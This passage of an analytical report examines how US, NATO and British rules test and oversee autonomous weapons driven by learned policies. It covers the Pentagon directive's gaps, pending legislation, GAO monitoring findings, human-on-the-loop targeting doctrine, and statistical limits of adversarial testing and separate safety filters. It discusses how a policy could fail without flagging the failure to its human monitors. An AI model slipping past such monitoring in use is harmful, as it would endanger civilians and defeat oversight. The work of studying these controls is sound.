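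Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must also verify that somebody is monitoring for changes in its environment, data and use, and that developers can reprogram it quickly. If the expected countermeasures change substantially, the weapon needs a new review.

These requirements cover many of the right subjects but set few measurable standards. The directive does not specify how long a test team should search for weaknesses, whether it may practise against a copy of the policy, or how many clean trials give "sufficient confidence". It requires unintended engagements to be reduced to "acceptable levels" but gives no number. The duty to ask the operator also assumes that the system can tell when it is outside its limits. A policy that mistook a relief flight for an attack would not detect a problem, so it would not ask.

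The directive's coverage also has gaps. Supervised weapons that defend an occupied base against sudden or mass attacks do not need the senior review if they select only equipment as targets, though they still need testing. An air-defence gun like Palmas's could fall into this group. The directive does not cover planning tools such as COA-GPT, because they are not weapons. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

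CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later, worried that a rapid revision could shorten testing. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but Military Times still described the 2023 version as the requirement on 16 September, and no replacement appears to have been published by early December.

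A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would put the directive's reviews into law. The bill would also require ways for operators to intervene and a central record of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon's test office would have to ensure that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, but the Pentagon asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds the same year. The bill had not become law by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and it expires on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not finish it.

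Practice may fall short of the existing rules. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials working on ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether their system would be continuously monitored in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this.

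The Pentagon wants faster approvals. In a memorandum on counter-drone weapons, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, it tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to reuse earlier test data for comparable decisions. Reusing data makes sense for checking whether a gun is safe to handle, but old data on how a learned policy performs may be misleading once opponents have changed their tactics, even if the gun and its software are the same.

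US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. But under this arrangement, the person has to notice a problem instead of waiting to be asked, and the flight-task experiment suggests that people often miss what the machine doesn't flag.

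NATO and British rules are more general. NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for systems that people can disengage when they behave in unintended ways, and for testing within well-defined uses. Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, and systems that are demonstrably reliable and robust. Neither includes a test for unfamiliar behaviour by an adversary. The American principles also call for testing within defined uses, but an unforeseen event may fall outside all of them.

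### What a test could certify

A test can measure how often a detector raises false alarms in ordinary conditions, how many surprises from a published list it catches, and how long officers take to respond. Testers can also report that a skilled team with a copy of the policy failed to beat the system. That result is useful only if they state how much computing the team had, since the Go adversaries that looked weak early in training often won later.

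Tests would be more informative if they used surprises the developers had not seen. Suppose independent teams invent 30, including rivals who act confused or conciliatory, and the policy either handles each one correctly or asks a person in time. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 surprises with no failures. The bound applies only to the kinds of surprise such teams think of, and each surprise can be used only once because developers will train on it afterwards.

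The Pentagon's new effort to speed up work on autonomous weapons could supply some of these trials. Its leaders say that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Competitions reward systems that win, so a policy would gain nothing by holding fire on a relief flight unless the organisers included such a flight and scored the decision.

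Some limits can be tested without predicting what the rival will do. A separate device can physically prevent a gun from firing beyond a certain range or outside a certain arc, whatever the policy outputs. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends a similar separation, in which a learned model supplies information and a separate safety filter accepts, changes or rejects each action under its own assumptions. An engineer can check the gun's device thoroughly because it has only a few states. But the check covers only where the gun can fire, so the gun could still fire on a relief flight within the permitted arc.
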